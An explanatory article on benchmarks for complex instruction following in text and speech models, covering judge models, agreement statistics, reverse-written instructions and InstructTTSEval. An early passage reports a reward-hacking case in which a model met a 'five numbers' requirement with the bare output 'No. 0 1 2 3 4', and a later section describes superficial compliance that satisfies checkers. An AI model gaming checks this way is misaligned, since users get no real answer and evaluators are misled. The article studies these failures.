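# Measuring whether generative models follow complex natural-language instructions

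## What does it mean for a model to follow a complex instruction?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, speech, images or video. People steer them with instructions in ordinary language, which can be long. For example, a user may want an article of under 400 words, in a dry tone, with three headings and no mention of a competitor. Instruction following is the ability to produce what the user asked for, including meeting such conditions. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a method for scoring the models' outputs. An arithmetic benchmark can compare each answer with the correct one, but most instructions have no single correct output, which causes much of the difficulty in this field.

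### The request and its requirements

The *request* is the main task in an instruction, such as writing an article or reading a sentence aloud. A *requirement*, which many researchers call a "constraint", is one condition on the output, such as a word limit or a tone of voice. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, formally describes an instruction as a task *x* with constraints *c*₁ to *c*ₙ. A model has followed the instruction if its output *y* meets all *n* constraints.

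That definition does not require *y* to be a decent answer to *x*. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was given a request on its own, it wrote a substantive explanation that earned 9.33 out of 10 from judge models, which are AI models that grade outputs. When the answer also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checking program passed this output because it contains five numbers, but the judge models gave it 2.00. Yoon and colleagues therefore count an instruction as followed only when the output both answers the request and meets the requirements.

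It is less clear how to weigh meeting a requirement against general quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests models that score other models' answers, leaves open whether a poor answer that meets a requirement is better than a good answer that misses it. It avoids the question by comparing only answers from the same model, so that their general quality is roughly equal.

### What a program can check

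A *verifiable requirement* is one that a program can check without judgement. For example, *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a word counter can check a 400-word limit. But the paper also notes that a program that inspects only the output cannot tell whether the model obeyed an instruction such as "read each file individually", because obeying it leaves no trace in the text.

Other requirements need a reader to judge them. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, sorts its 642 requirements by how they can be checked. A program can test the form of a heading, and a judge model with written pass and fail conditions can decide whether an explanation is concise. Only a person can assess "aesthetic fluency", and *Harness-IF* leaves requirements of that kind out of its scores. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, also filters out requirements that are too subjective.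 It tried each candidate requirement in 100 different tasks and kept it only if every judge found it non-subjective in at least 70 of them. These exclusions make scores more dependable, but they also mean that a score covers only the part of what people want that someone knew how to check.

An *open-ended instruction* is one that many different outputs could satisfy and that no program can fully check. For example, a user might give a speech model the sentence "My sister is coming on Sunday, and she is bringing the dog" with the instruction "Read this as an elderly woman, slowly at first, then faster, and stress the word Sunday." The request is to read the sentence aloud. The requirements set several *attributes*, which are properties of the output that an instruction can control. Here, the attributes are the speaker's age and sex, the speed at the start and at the end, and the stressed word.

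A program can measure how fast a voice speaks. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Mean?*, tested how well speech systems carry out style instructions, and they measured speaking rate in words per second after trimming the silence from both ends of the recording. If a voice takes four seconds over the first six words of a sentence and two seconds over the last six, its rate doubles from 1.5 to 3 words per second. But the average over the whole sentence is 2 words per second, the same as for a steady reading of the same length. So the program has to measure the two halves separately, and somebody has to decide how much faster counts as "faster", because listeners may not notice a rise of 3%.

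Judging a speaker's age or which word is stressed requires human listeners. Lin and colleagues had people choose whether a voice sounded like a child, a teenager, an adult or an elderly person, or was unclear. For stress, one of their prompts was nearly the one above ("placing special stress on the term 'Sundays'"), and listeners picked the most prominent word in the sentence. An instrument can measure a word's pitch, length and loudness, but stress is the impression they make together. Some researchers train classifiers to predict age or emphasis from the sound, but Lin and colleagues distrust them as a substitute for listeners because a classifier may inherit the biases of its training data. Measurement can only partly settle the speaker's sex, since average pitch is a clue but many women have low voices.

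The requirements also make each other harder to meet. Speakers often stress a word by drawing it out, but here "Sunday" comes just where the reading should begin to speed up.

Many recordings would satisfy this instruction. The woman could be 70 or 90, hoarse or clear, and could speed up gradually or all at once after the comma. *MINT-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a speech benchmark in ten languages, calls speech "inherently one-to-many" for this reason. It gives a separate score to systems that produce different-sounding voices for the same instruction, provided each voice follows it well. A checker that compared every output with a single reference recording would mark down most of the good ones.

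### Stated and realised control

*Stated control* is what the instruction asks for. *Realised control* is the effect of the instruction that an instrument can measure, or a person can perceive, in the output. An output can match an instruction without being affected by it. For example, if a system's default voice is that of an elderly woman, its recordings will fit part of the instruction above even if the system ignores it. *SEQUOR* discards requirements that a model would meet without being asked.

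An output can closely match an instruction and still miss part of it. For example, a recording might have a convincingly aged voice, start slowly, speed up and stress the word "dog". Most people would say it was close to what the user wanted. But if the user wanted the stress to correct someone who thought the sister was coming on Saturday, the recording fails at its main purpose. A single rating of overall similarity would barely reflect that failure, so it is now common in this field to split an instruction into its requirements and check each one separately.

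### What the older measures capture

Speech researchers had quality measures long before anyone could instruct a voice in plain language. The most common is word error rate. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) defines it as the number of substituted, missing and added words in a speech recogniser's transcript of the recording, divided by the number of words in the intended text. If the transcript reads "My sister is coming Sunday, and she is bringing the fog", one word is missing and another is substituted, which makes two errors in twelve words, or about 17%. The measure captures only whether the right words came out, so a bored young man could read the sentence with an error rate of zero even if the instruction described a different voice.

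Speaker similarity measures how alike two voices are. A model turns each recording into a list of numbers that characterises the speaker, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This suits voice cloning, where there is an original voice to copy, but not a typed description such as "an elderly woman", where there is no recording to compare with.

For a mean opinion score, people listen to recordings and rate each from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and researchers average the ratings. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes two related tests: a comparison test, in which listeners rate how much more natural one of two clips sounds on a scale from −3 to +3, and a five-point rating of how alike two speakers are. Because listeners cost money, many researchers use a model to predict the opinion score. *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of current practice in speech evaluation,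 reports that these predictions become much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of audio. It also reports that real opinion scores now cluster near the top of the scale, since most systems sound good. These tests usually measure how natural the speech sounds, and speech can sound natural without meeting any of the instruction's requirements.

Chen and colleagues' results show that the word error rate indicates little about control. In English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiniMax-Speech-2.7 both had an error rate of 1.4%, but Gemini scored 2.44 out of 3 on following the instruction and MiniMax scored 1.95. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-TTS had almost the same error rate, 1.7%, and scored 1.69.

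The older measure sometimes even penalises speech that follows the instruction. When a user asks for a strong accent or a few coughs, a speech recogniser may mistranscribe a recording that does exactly that, so Chen and colleagues switch off the word check for such items. Yang and colleagues describe a related problem in training, where speech models rewarded for a low word error rate tend to drift into a monotone. Even if the words are clear, that is a poor result for a user who asked for a change of pace.

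For text, the counterpart is the overall preference vote. In a typical example, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people typed in a question or drew one from a bank, read replies from two unnamed models, and picked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that weren't ties. It won 57% when the two were close in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Bulleted lists and bold type also helped. Longer answers are often more complete, so the preference is partly reasonable, but it is a problem if the instruction sets a word limit. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had already found that the ranking on a much larger public leaderboard changed once they adjusted for length and formatting. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects evidence that raters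 also favour answers that sound assertive or agree with them.

Even an unbiased voter's preference for answer A over answer B doesn't show that A followed the instruction, because both answers may have broken the same requirement.

### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark for instruction following has the same five parts. The table shows them with the choices that Chen and colleagues made for MINT-Bench.

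| Part | What it is | In MINT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Set of instructions | The test items | About 1,000 instructions, each with a text to read, in both English and Chinese; about 300 in each of eight other languages |
| Systems tested | The models that produce outputs | Fourteen speech systems, six of them commercial |
| Checker | The program, judge model or person that decides whether an output complies | A speech recogniser for the words; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, listening to the audio, for the instruction |
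| Combining rule | The arithmetic that turns single verdicts into a score | The average verdict from 1 to 3, scaled down for systems that often get the words wrong |
| Validation | A comparison of the checker's verdicts with people's | In English, agreement of 74.8 between the judge model and the human consensus, against 77.3 among the people |

A weakness in any one part affects the final score. In MINT-Bench, a Gemini model wrote the instructions, another judged the recordings, and Gemini systems took the top two places in English. This doesn't prove favouritism, since those systems may simply be the best, but it is a good reason to compare the judge's ratings with people's.

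In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply *construct validity*, a concept from psychological testing, to benchmarks. A benchmark uses a task and a metric to stand in for some phenomenon, and it has construct validity to the degree that its score supports claims about that phenomenon. They reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For at least part of their scoring, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching with a known answer, 17.1% used judge models and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching doesn't work for open-ended instructions, so benchmarks for them depend on judge models and human ratings, the two less common methods.

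### Measuring agreement with kappa

Validation usually ends in a figure for how often two raters agree, and the raw percentage flatters them. Suppose a person and a judge model each decide whether 100 recordings meet a requirement, and they give the same verdict on 80. If each says yes half the time, two people tossing coins would already agree on about 50. *Kappa* corrects for this. The reasoning, as *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* lays it out, is to take the lucky agreements away from both the agreements and the total. With *P*ₐ for the observed agreement and *P*꜀ for the agreement due to chance:

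κ = (*P*ₐ − *P*꜀) / (1 − *P*꜀) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran a check very close to this example in *INSTRUCTTTSEVAL*, an earlier speech benchmark. They paired half of their recordings with the right description and half with a random one. Their judge model matched the majority of three people 79% of the time. If the judge and the human majority each said yes about half the time, kappa would be roughly 0.58.

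The correction for chance agreement lowers scores most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If two raters each say yes to 90% of outputs at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa slightly below zero. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an extreme case from health care, in which eight raters reached 97% agreement on one item but had a kappa of 0.027 because almost every answer was identical. There were too few cases of the rarer answer to show whether the raters could recognise one, so the low kappa does not mean they were careless. Benchmarks have the same problem when models meet most requirements.

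People do not always agree with each other either. In Lin and colleagues' study, listeners judging clips with known answers had a kappa of 0.44 for the speaker's age and 0.41 for the stressed word. When they rated the strength of an emotion on a five-point scale, kappa was 0.23 in one task and 0.17 in another. Part of that drop may come from the scale, since the basic form of kappa counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement. Even so, we can't expect a judge model to agree with an individual listener much more than listeners agree with one another.

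## How are test instructions written backwards from finished recordings and texts?

Anyone who invents complex instructions from scratch will write some that nobody could follow, such as a request for a whisper that carries across a crowded hall, or for a poem that rhymes throughout and never repeats a sound. Researchers learn nothing about a model when it fails to follow an impossible instruction.

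In *reverse annotation*, researchers take a finished work, such as an article or a recording, and write an instruction that it would satisfy. The work then becomes the *reference output* for that instruction. Researchers use this method mainly because the reference output proves that the instruction can be satisfied. It also supplies realistic combinations of attributes, because a real speaker's pitch, pace and mood usually fit together. But the proof holds only if the instruction describes the work correctly, and researchers leave the writing to AI models because a benchmark needs so many instructions.

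### From training data to tests

Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *LongForm*, called the method "reverse instructions" and used it to make training data for language models. Developers at the time could pay people to write examples, which was expensive, or have a model invent both the instruction and the answer, which was unreliable. *LongForm* cites a finding that only 54% of the examples in Self-Instruct, a well-known model-invented set, were valid. Köksal and colleagues instead used human-written texts as the answers and had a model write only the instructions.

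Köksal and colleagues sampled 10,000 web pages and the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles, showed each text to OpenAI's GPT-3, and asked what kind of instruction it could be the answer to. One of the web texts is by someone who loves pizza rolls, especially dipped in ranch or mixed into macaroni and cheese, and expects to die of them before turning 30. GPT-3 produced the instruction "Describe your favorite snack food." The text satisfies that instruction, but so would thousands of others, and the instruction leaves out almost everything particular about the text. Such an instruction is fine for training, but a test needs instructions with requirements that somebody can check. The researchers added one such requirement to 30% of the instructions by specifying a length, such as a number of sentences or words. They took the length from the text itself, so the text automatically met the requirement.

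Köksal and colleagues also set aside 2,045 of their 27,739 examples as a test. They scored models with METEOR, which measures how much the words of an output overlap with those of the reference output. A funny piece about popcorn would therefore score badly on the snack instruction despite following it perfectly. Köksal and colleagues list later work that filtered out bad instructions, rewrote the source texts and extended the method to 200 languages.

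InstructTTSEval, the speech benchmark that Huang and colleagues released in June 2025, also uses reverse annotation, but it compares each output with the instruction rather than with the reference recording. The reference recordings are the source of the instructions and a standard for the scores.

### From a film clip to three instructions

Huang and colleagues wanted expressive speech, so they took it from films, television dramas and variety shows. They used an existing dataset and about 6,000 hours of speech that they collected and transcribed themselves. They used software to cut the speech they had collected into single-speaker clips of under 30 seconds.

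Huang and colleagues then kept only clips that scored at least 2.8 on a model that predicts sound quality, lasted more than three seconds, and contained more than ten words, or characters in Chinese. Another model rated how agitated and how forceful the speaker sounded, and clips had to score above 0.8 on both. They didn't filter by how pleasant the emotion was, so joy and rage could both pass. This left 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese clips, about ten seconds long on average.

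The last filter also limits what the benchmark can measure, because recordings of a bored clerk or a calm narrator will rarely pass it. *Poly-InstructTTS* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists other things that are scarce in the benchmark, including regional accents, hesitant speech, and very subtle or very extreme emotions.

Next, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described 12 attributes of the voice in each clip: gender, pitch, speed, volume, age, clarity, fluency, accent, texture, emotion, tone and personality. Huang and colleagues told it to note how these changed during the clip, since a speaker may begin calmly and end up shouting, and to avoid the word "moderate". Avoiding that word makes the descriptions more varied, but it may also lead Gemini to exaggerate how distinctive an ordinary voice is. Gemini's description, essentially a list of attributes, is the instruction for the first task,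 Acoustic-Parameter Specification.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the instructions for the other two tasks from Gemini's description, without hearing the clip. For the Descriptive-Style Directive, it turned the list of attributes into a free-form direction. Half the time it received all 12 attributes. Otherwise, each attribute could be dropped at random to imitate users who leave things unsaid, with a probability of up to 50% for pitch, speed or volume but at most 20% for emotion, tone or personality. Any choice a system makes for a missing attribute is acceptable. On average, just under ten attributes remained, but the prompt limited GPT-4o to four or five in each direction, so these instructions contain far fewer requirements than the lists.

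For the role-play task, GPT-4o was given the attributes and wrote a character or scene that would explain them. One of the several prompts Huang and colleagues used for this forbids any acoustic detail, but its example answers include a commentator with "swift, clear enunciation" and a poet who speaks slowly. As a result, some role-play instructions leave the whole voice to be inferred, while others describe part of it.

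The paper shows the three instructions for one English clip, in which the speaker warns that something will become public, the papers will print it and everyone in town will know.

| Task | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Attribute list | Pitch: "High female pitch, rising sharply". Speed: "Rapidly accelerates with panic". Emotion: "Escalating panic, anxiety". The list goes on to cover the other attributes. |
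| Free-form direction | A high-pitched female voice that starts at a normal pitch and climbs "markedly under emotional pressure" |
| Role-play | Someone on the phone tries to describe an accident to emergency responders, with urgency and anxiety |

The role-play scene doesn't fit the words. GPT-4o was given the description of the voice but no transcript, so it invented an emergency call for a line that sounds like a threatened scandal. A system has to read a sentence about newspapers as if reporting a crash. The scene also drops the detail that the speaker is a woman, so a frightened man's voice would fit it equally well.

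With three instructions for each of 2,000 clips, the benchmark has 6,000 instructions.

### The scoring rule and the main results

Gemini 2.5 Pro is also the judge model. It describes a system's recording attribute by attribute, then gives one true-or-false verdict on whether the recording follows the whole instruction. The verdict is true if the main attributes match without conflict, and false if at least one key attribute clearly conflicts or the overall impression is wrong. Under the judge's instructions, an obvious mismatch in the speaker's sex or age is enough for a false verdict. The score is the percentage of true verdicts.

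The rule leaves the judge to decide which attributes are "key". It also gives a recording that clearly misses one key attribute the same mark as one that does not follow the instruction at all, whereas Chen and colleagues have a middle grade for partial success. But judging this way is fast and cheap, costing about $12.80 for one system on all the English instructions.

| | English attribute list | English free-form | English role-play | Chinese role-play |
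|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference recordings | 96.2 | 89.4 | 67.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini Flash (Google) | 92.3 | 93.8 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 87.6 | 86.0 | 67.2 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini-TTS (OpenAI) | 76.4 | 74.3 | 54.8 | 46.0 |
| Hume (commercial) | 83.0 | 75.3 | 54.3 | – |
| VoxInstruct (open) | 54.9 | 57.0 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
| Parler-TTS-mini (open) | 63.4 | 48.7 | 28.6 | – |

Part of the gap between commercial and open systems comes from the set-up. The two Gemini systems and GPT-4o-mini-TTS speak only in preset voices, so for each item Huang and colleagues picked a random male or female voice to match the clip's description. A system fails if it gets the speaker's sex wrong. This choice ensured that the commercial systems got it right, while VoxInstruct and the other open systems had to infer it from the instruction.

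Preset voices also have a drawback. Huang and colleagues found that the Gemini and OpenAI systems could not produce a child's voice, while some open systems produced a convincing one. Parler-TTS-large scored only 31.2 in English role-play but imitated a trembling old storyteller well. In their examples, no system sighed or screamed when asked.

### How can a system beat the original recording?

If every instruction described its clip correctly and the judge made no mistakes, the reference recordings would score 100. They lost 3.8 points on the attribute lists, 10.6 on the free-form directions and 32.8 on role-play.

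For the lists, Gemini compared each clip with its own description and rejected about one in 26. More clips failed after GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions. Huang and colleagues point out that the rewritten instructions may deviate from the recording because GPT-4o never heard it. The role-play instructions involve the most rewriting. Many scenes could explain a fast, tense, high voice, and each scene suggests further details that the clip may not have. Some of the 328 failed English role-play clips may be good matches that the judge wrongly rejected, and the scores can't separate these from clips that don't fit their instructions. Either way, the judge did not accept the original recording for about a third of the role-play instructions, which weakens the main attraction of reverse annotation, that the recording proves the instruction can be satisfied.

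A system that reads the instruction has an advantage over the actor, who was playing a different scene. If a caption calls a greyish coat in a photograph "bright green", a painter working from the caption will match that description better than the photograph does. Similarly, Gemini Flash could perform the emergency call, which was not the scene the actress was playing.

Gemini Flash's score of 80.1, against 67.2 for the recordings, therefore means that this judge rated its speech as fitting the wording of the instruction more often than the source clips did. Chance variation over 1,000 items would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 points, so the 12.9-point lead isn't luck. It might come from subtle control or from broad, obvious acting. It doesn't mean that Gemini Flash acts better than film actors, and Huang and colleagues judged that every system still fell well short of the recordings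 in naturalness and expressiveness.

### Gemini as describer, judge and competitor

Google's models had three jobs in this benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the clips and judged the outputs, and two Gemini speech systems competed.

When one model both describes and judges recordings, it can make the same mistake in both steps, so the score doesn't reveal it. If Gemini describes a hoarse 40-year-old man as elderly, it will probably pass the original clip and any system that sounds hoarse in the same way. It might fail a system that produced an elderly voice without the hoarseness. The reference recordings' score of 96.2 on the attribute lists therefore shows that Gemini is consistent, but is much weaker evidence that its descriptions are right.

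Gemini models served as both judge and competitor, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's high scores may partly reflect the tendency of language models to favour their own outputs. The scores could also be high because models from one company have learned similar interpretations of how "slightly bossy" sounds.

Human ratings partly support the judge's scores. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how well systems followed the benchmark's instructions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini Flash got 3.71 and Gemini Pro 3.70, far above GPT-4o-mini-TTS at 2.66 and VoxInstruct at 2.59, so the Gemini systems' lead over those two is not just favouritism by the judge. But the listeners rated the two Gemini systems almost equally, while the judge had placed them 13 points apart in English role-play.

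The same study has a more extreme case. Zhang and colleagues' own system, Poly-InstructTTS, scored 88.7 in English role-play, 21.5 points above the reference recordings and 20.3 above Qwen3-TTS, an open system from 2026. Across the whole benchmark, its lead over Qwen3-TTS in the automatic judge's scores was smaller, at about 8 points, but listeners still barely heard a difference. They gave Poly-InstructTTS 3.81 and Qwen3-TTS 3.76, with margins of error of up to 0.10.

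Its training data may explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues trained the system on 1,000 hours of film and television speech, with instructions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the clips. The test was made in nearly the same way, so the system had been trained on the same kind of acting and style of description. If any of the test clips were in the training data, the score would be even less informative. *MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (2026), a report on another speech system, describes a search of the training data for the test transcripts to check for such overlap.

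Zhang and colleagues also wrote 200 new items in the benchmark's format to cover accents and styles it lacks. GPT-4o-mini-TTS's role-play score rose from 54.8 on the original items to 91.5 on the new ones, while its listener rating rose only from 2.66 to 2.80. The same system can evidently get a mediocre or an excellent score depending on how the scenes are written.

### What the validation tested

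Huang and colleagues' judge model agreed with the human majority 79% of the time on average across six small tests, one for each task in each language. Each test had 50 reference recordings, 25 paired with the right instruction and 25 with one from another clip chosen at random. Three graduate students judged the pairs, and the table shows how often Gemini agreed with their majority vote.

| | Attribute list | Free-form | Role-play | Average |
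|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 78% | 66% | 76.7% |
| Chinese | 88% | 80% | 76% | 81.3% |
| Both | 87% | 79% | 71% | 79.0% |

Gemini and the students agreed least on English role-play, where Gemini Flash beat the recordings. They gave the same verdict on 33 of 50 pairs, or 66%. If each judged half the pairs a match, kappa would be 0.32. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true agreement rate might be anywhere from 53%, barely better than chance, to 79%. The students also agreed with one another less on role-play than on the other tasks, so the human verdicts used to check Gemini were less certain.

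Even the higher figures come from an easy test. An instruction from a random clip usually describes a different sort of person in a different mood, so a judge needs to notice only one obvious conflict to reject it. Suppose that men and women each speak half of the clips. A checker that recognised only the speaker's sex would accept all 25 correct attribute lists and reject about half of the 25 wrong ones, so it would be right about 75% of the time. Huang and colleagues also warned their judge that the description was very likely to conflict with the speech, especially on the speaker's sex, which suits a set in which half the pairs are deliberately wrong.

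A speech system's mistakes differ from random mismatches because the system generates its speech from the instruction. For the panicking woman in the example, a random mismatch might be a cheerful old man. A near miss would be a woman who sounds panicked from the first word, so her voice never rises or speeds up. Most of the attributes are right, but the changes that the instruction asks for are missing. A judge can reject every random mismatch and still be unable to tell a near miss from a success, which is the ability that ranking good systems mainly depends on.

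Huang and colleagues note that random pairing can also make the test unfairly hard, because a swapped instruction sometimes happens to fit. If two clips both contain angry young men, it isn't clear that the swapped instruction should be labelled "false".

All 300 recordings in the validation were human speech from the reference set. But the benchmark is meant to score synthesised speech, which has its own faults, such as flat delivery, odd rhythm, or an emotion that people recognise but don't believe. The validation had no examples of these faults, and people and Gemini may well react differently to them.

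*JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this matters. The paper introduces a related Chinese test of synthesised voices, with two to four attributes in each instruction, and compares judge models with nine audio professionals. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the professionals on 79.9% of single attributes, but on only 56.1% of overall verdicts for an instruction, which is the kind of verdict InstructTTSEval uses.

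### Newer scores with new judges

Google has since withdrawn the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that judged the original outputs, so recent scores come from other models. Several groups have tested Qwen3-TTS, and their results show how much the change of judge matters. Its developers reported scores of 68.4 in English role-play and 65.1 in Chinese in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). It was then a baseline in *FireRedAudio* (2026), *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), *JoyAI-Voice 2.0*, and *VoTSpeech* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the last of which tested only in Chinese.

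| Qwen3-TTS as scored by | Judge | English role-play | Chinese attribute list | Chinese free-form | Chinese role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FireRedAudio* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.2 | 83.7 | 81.7 | 65.8 |
| *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.9 | 79.0 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9 | 85.9 | 81.1 | 62.9 |
| Yang and colleagues (*VoTSpeech*) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 87.1 | 76.0 | 55.2 |

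The Chinese role-play scores range from 55.2 to 65.8 even among the three groups that name the same judge. That difference is too large to be due to chance over 1,000 items. The groups may have used different prompts, different speech generation settings, or different versions of the judge with the same name.

This spread is as large as many of the improvements that developers report. Yang and colleagues report a score of 66.9 for their own system in Chinese role-play, 11.7 points above their score for Qwen3-TTS. The lead would be 1.1 points if they used the Qwen3-TTS score from *FireRedAudio*. Their 24 listeners rated how well the two systems followed instructions at 4.26 and 4.06, with margins of about 0.2 each, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

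Some tables also mix scores from different judges. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* takes its scores for older systems from another report and presents them as new scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the six scores for VoxInstruct match, to the first decimal place, those that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, so somebody most likely copied them.

Large differences between systems remain despite the changes of judge. The best open system in Huang and colleagues' own tests scored 39.3 in English role-play, while Qwen3-TTS scores above 60 with every judge. Newer systems score somewhat higher. *FireRedAudio* reports 70.3 in English role-play for its own system, and *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* gives 65.2 in English and 75.5 in Chinese. These scores are not directly comparable with the 67.2 and 69.8 of the reference recordings, which came from the judge that Google withdrew. None of the four groups reports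 a new score for the film clips.

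## What goes wrong when instructions are written backwards, and what are the alternatives?

Instructions that a model writes from a finished article often stay too close to their source, whereas those in InstructTTSEval drifted away from the original recordings. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a local news story about students in Alaska who walked out of class in protests organised by the Alaska Association of Student Government. The model that wrote the requirements produced "Identify the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organizer of the protest", even though it had been instructed to avoid proper nouns. A model taking the test can meet this requirement by copying the name into its article.

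The same thing happens in fiction. In one source story, fine china and scented candles crash to the floor, and the matching requirement is that the story include broken fine china and scented candles.

A model should copy the organiser's name into the article if the user asks for it. But few users know such details before the article exists, so the instruction is unrealistic, and researchers learn little from watching a model repeat a phrase from its prompt. Given a long list of such requirements, a model can nearly rebuild the source article by putting them in order and adding transitions. Sharma and colleagues also worry that developers who reward models for meeting such requirements would teach them to copy from the prompt.

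Some researchers want reverse-written instructions to leak content from the original text when the instructions are used for training. *HSS-Synth* (2026), which describes a way of making training data for the humanities and social sciences, rejects an instruction if it lacks the text's core content. That is reasonable when the aim is to teach a model to produce that text. It is harder to defend in a test, but *HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, puts a model-written summary of the reference text into many of its instructions.

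### Three remedies for copying

Sharma and colleagues took 25 articles from US local news, which models are less likely to have memorised than famous stories. For each article, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini wrote a request and 39 requirements, giving 975 requirements in total. GPT-5 Mini and the much weaker Llama-3 8B then wrote articles of about 500 words to meet them. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the articles met each requirement.

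The main remedy for the leak is to write requirements from two articles. A program finds another article that is similar to the first but not a near-duplicate, and GPT-4.1 Mini writes requirements that both articles satisfy. This excludes details that appear in only one article. For the Alaska story, the name disappears, and the new requirement is to include the involvement of "student government or community groups", so the model being tested has to decide which groups to write about.

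Requirements that fit two articles can be so bland that almost any article meets them, such as "Include detailed accounts of the middle portion of events". Sharma and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 Mini write an article from the request without seeing the requirements, and then replace every requirement the article met with a harder one. This check is a form of no-instruction baseline. Across news, stories and blogs, the article met 19–30% of the requirements written for a single article and 53–61% of those that fit two articles. A model scored on the unfiltered lists would get credit for these requirements whether or not it had read them.

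The last remedy changes the scoring. GPT-4.1 Mini summarizes each article to a quarter of its length, and the judge checks all the requirements again on the summary. Sharma and colleagues reason that the summary will keep requirements that are part of the "core narrative" and drop those the model tacked on as details.

The table shows the percentage of requirements that each model met in the news test.

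| Source of the requirements | GPT-5 Mini, full article | GPT-5 Mini, summary | Llama-3 8B, full article | Llama-3 8B, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 89.7 | 48.4 | 50.7 | 15.2 |
| Two articles | 95.1 | 65.7 | 57.9 | 27.7 |
| One article, easy ones replaced | 77.5 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 9.4 |
| Two articles, easy ones replaced | 78.2 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 10.6 |

The full method lowers GPT-5 Mini's score from 89.7% to 78.2% because it replaces the easy requirements. Replacing them works just as well when the requirements come from one article, and using two articles without replacing any makes the test easier. The second article mainly makes the requirements more general, and GPT-5 Mini meets more of them in a form that survives the summary (46.5% against 35.5%). Sharma and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4.1 Mini to write general requirements from a single article. With no requirements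 replaced, this barely changed GPT-5 Mini's scores but raised Llama-3 8B's summary score from 15.2% to 31.6%.

Replacing requirements may also make a list impossible to satisfy in full. GPT-4.1 Mini invented the harder requirements, so no finished article shows that they can be met, and in the news test they make up about half of the two-article list. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few may contradict each other, so some of the 21.8% of requirements that GPT-5 Mini missed may have been impossible to meet together with the rest.

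### Do the new requirements sound more natural?

To compare how natural human-written and model-written requirements sound, Sharma and colleagues paid crowd workers to write requirements for the same requests. Two people with master's degrees in computer science then chose the more natural of a human-written requirement and a model-written one.

| Model-written requirements | Human-written preferred | Tie | Model-written preferred |
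|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Two articles | 40% | 14% | 46% |
| Two articles, all made harder | 48% | 3% | 49% |
| Two articles, easy ones replaced | 41% | 11% | 48% |

Annotators preferred the human requirements to the ordinary ones by 23 points, and those from the full method to the human ones by 7. The direction is plausible, since nobody would think of the student association's name unprompted. But each annotator judged only about 25 pairs per method, so each gap has a margin of error of roughly 25 points. The two annotators agreed 60% of the time (kappa 0.31). The comparison supports the view that general requirements sound more natural than copied details, but it is far too small to show that they beat human ones. The crowd workers also didn't need an article, so their requirements may differ from those of someone who did.

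### Does failing the summary check mean that the compliance was superficial?

GPT-5 Mini met 89.7% of the ordinary requirements in its full articles and 48.4% in the summaries. Sharma and colleagues conclude that models meet a large portion of requirements superficially. Their example is a model asked for a happy ending that abruptly adds "this story has a happy ending".

A summary is a poor way to detect that fault, because it may well keep the sentence about how the story ends. It is also likely to leave out good details. In a sample list that Sharma and colleagues give GPT-4.1 Mini to imitate, an article about a Greek festival has to mention extra parking. One sentence about the parking is all that any reader would want, and a competent summary would omit it. The same goes for the organiser of the Alaska protests, where giving the organisation's name is enough.

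Length also matters, because a 125-word summary has about three words for each of the 39 requirements. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving the models the requirements and asking them to write 125-word articles directly. The table shows the results for one article's requirements, with the easy ones replaced. The scores differ slightly from the earlier ones because this was a separate run with different judges.

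| | Full article | Summary | Written short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, news | 78.8 | 29.3 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, stories | 94.6 | 56.2 | 63.9 |
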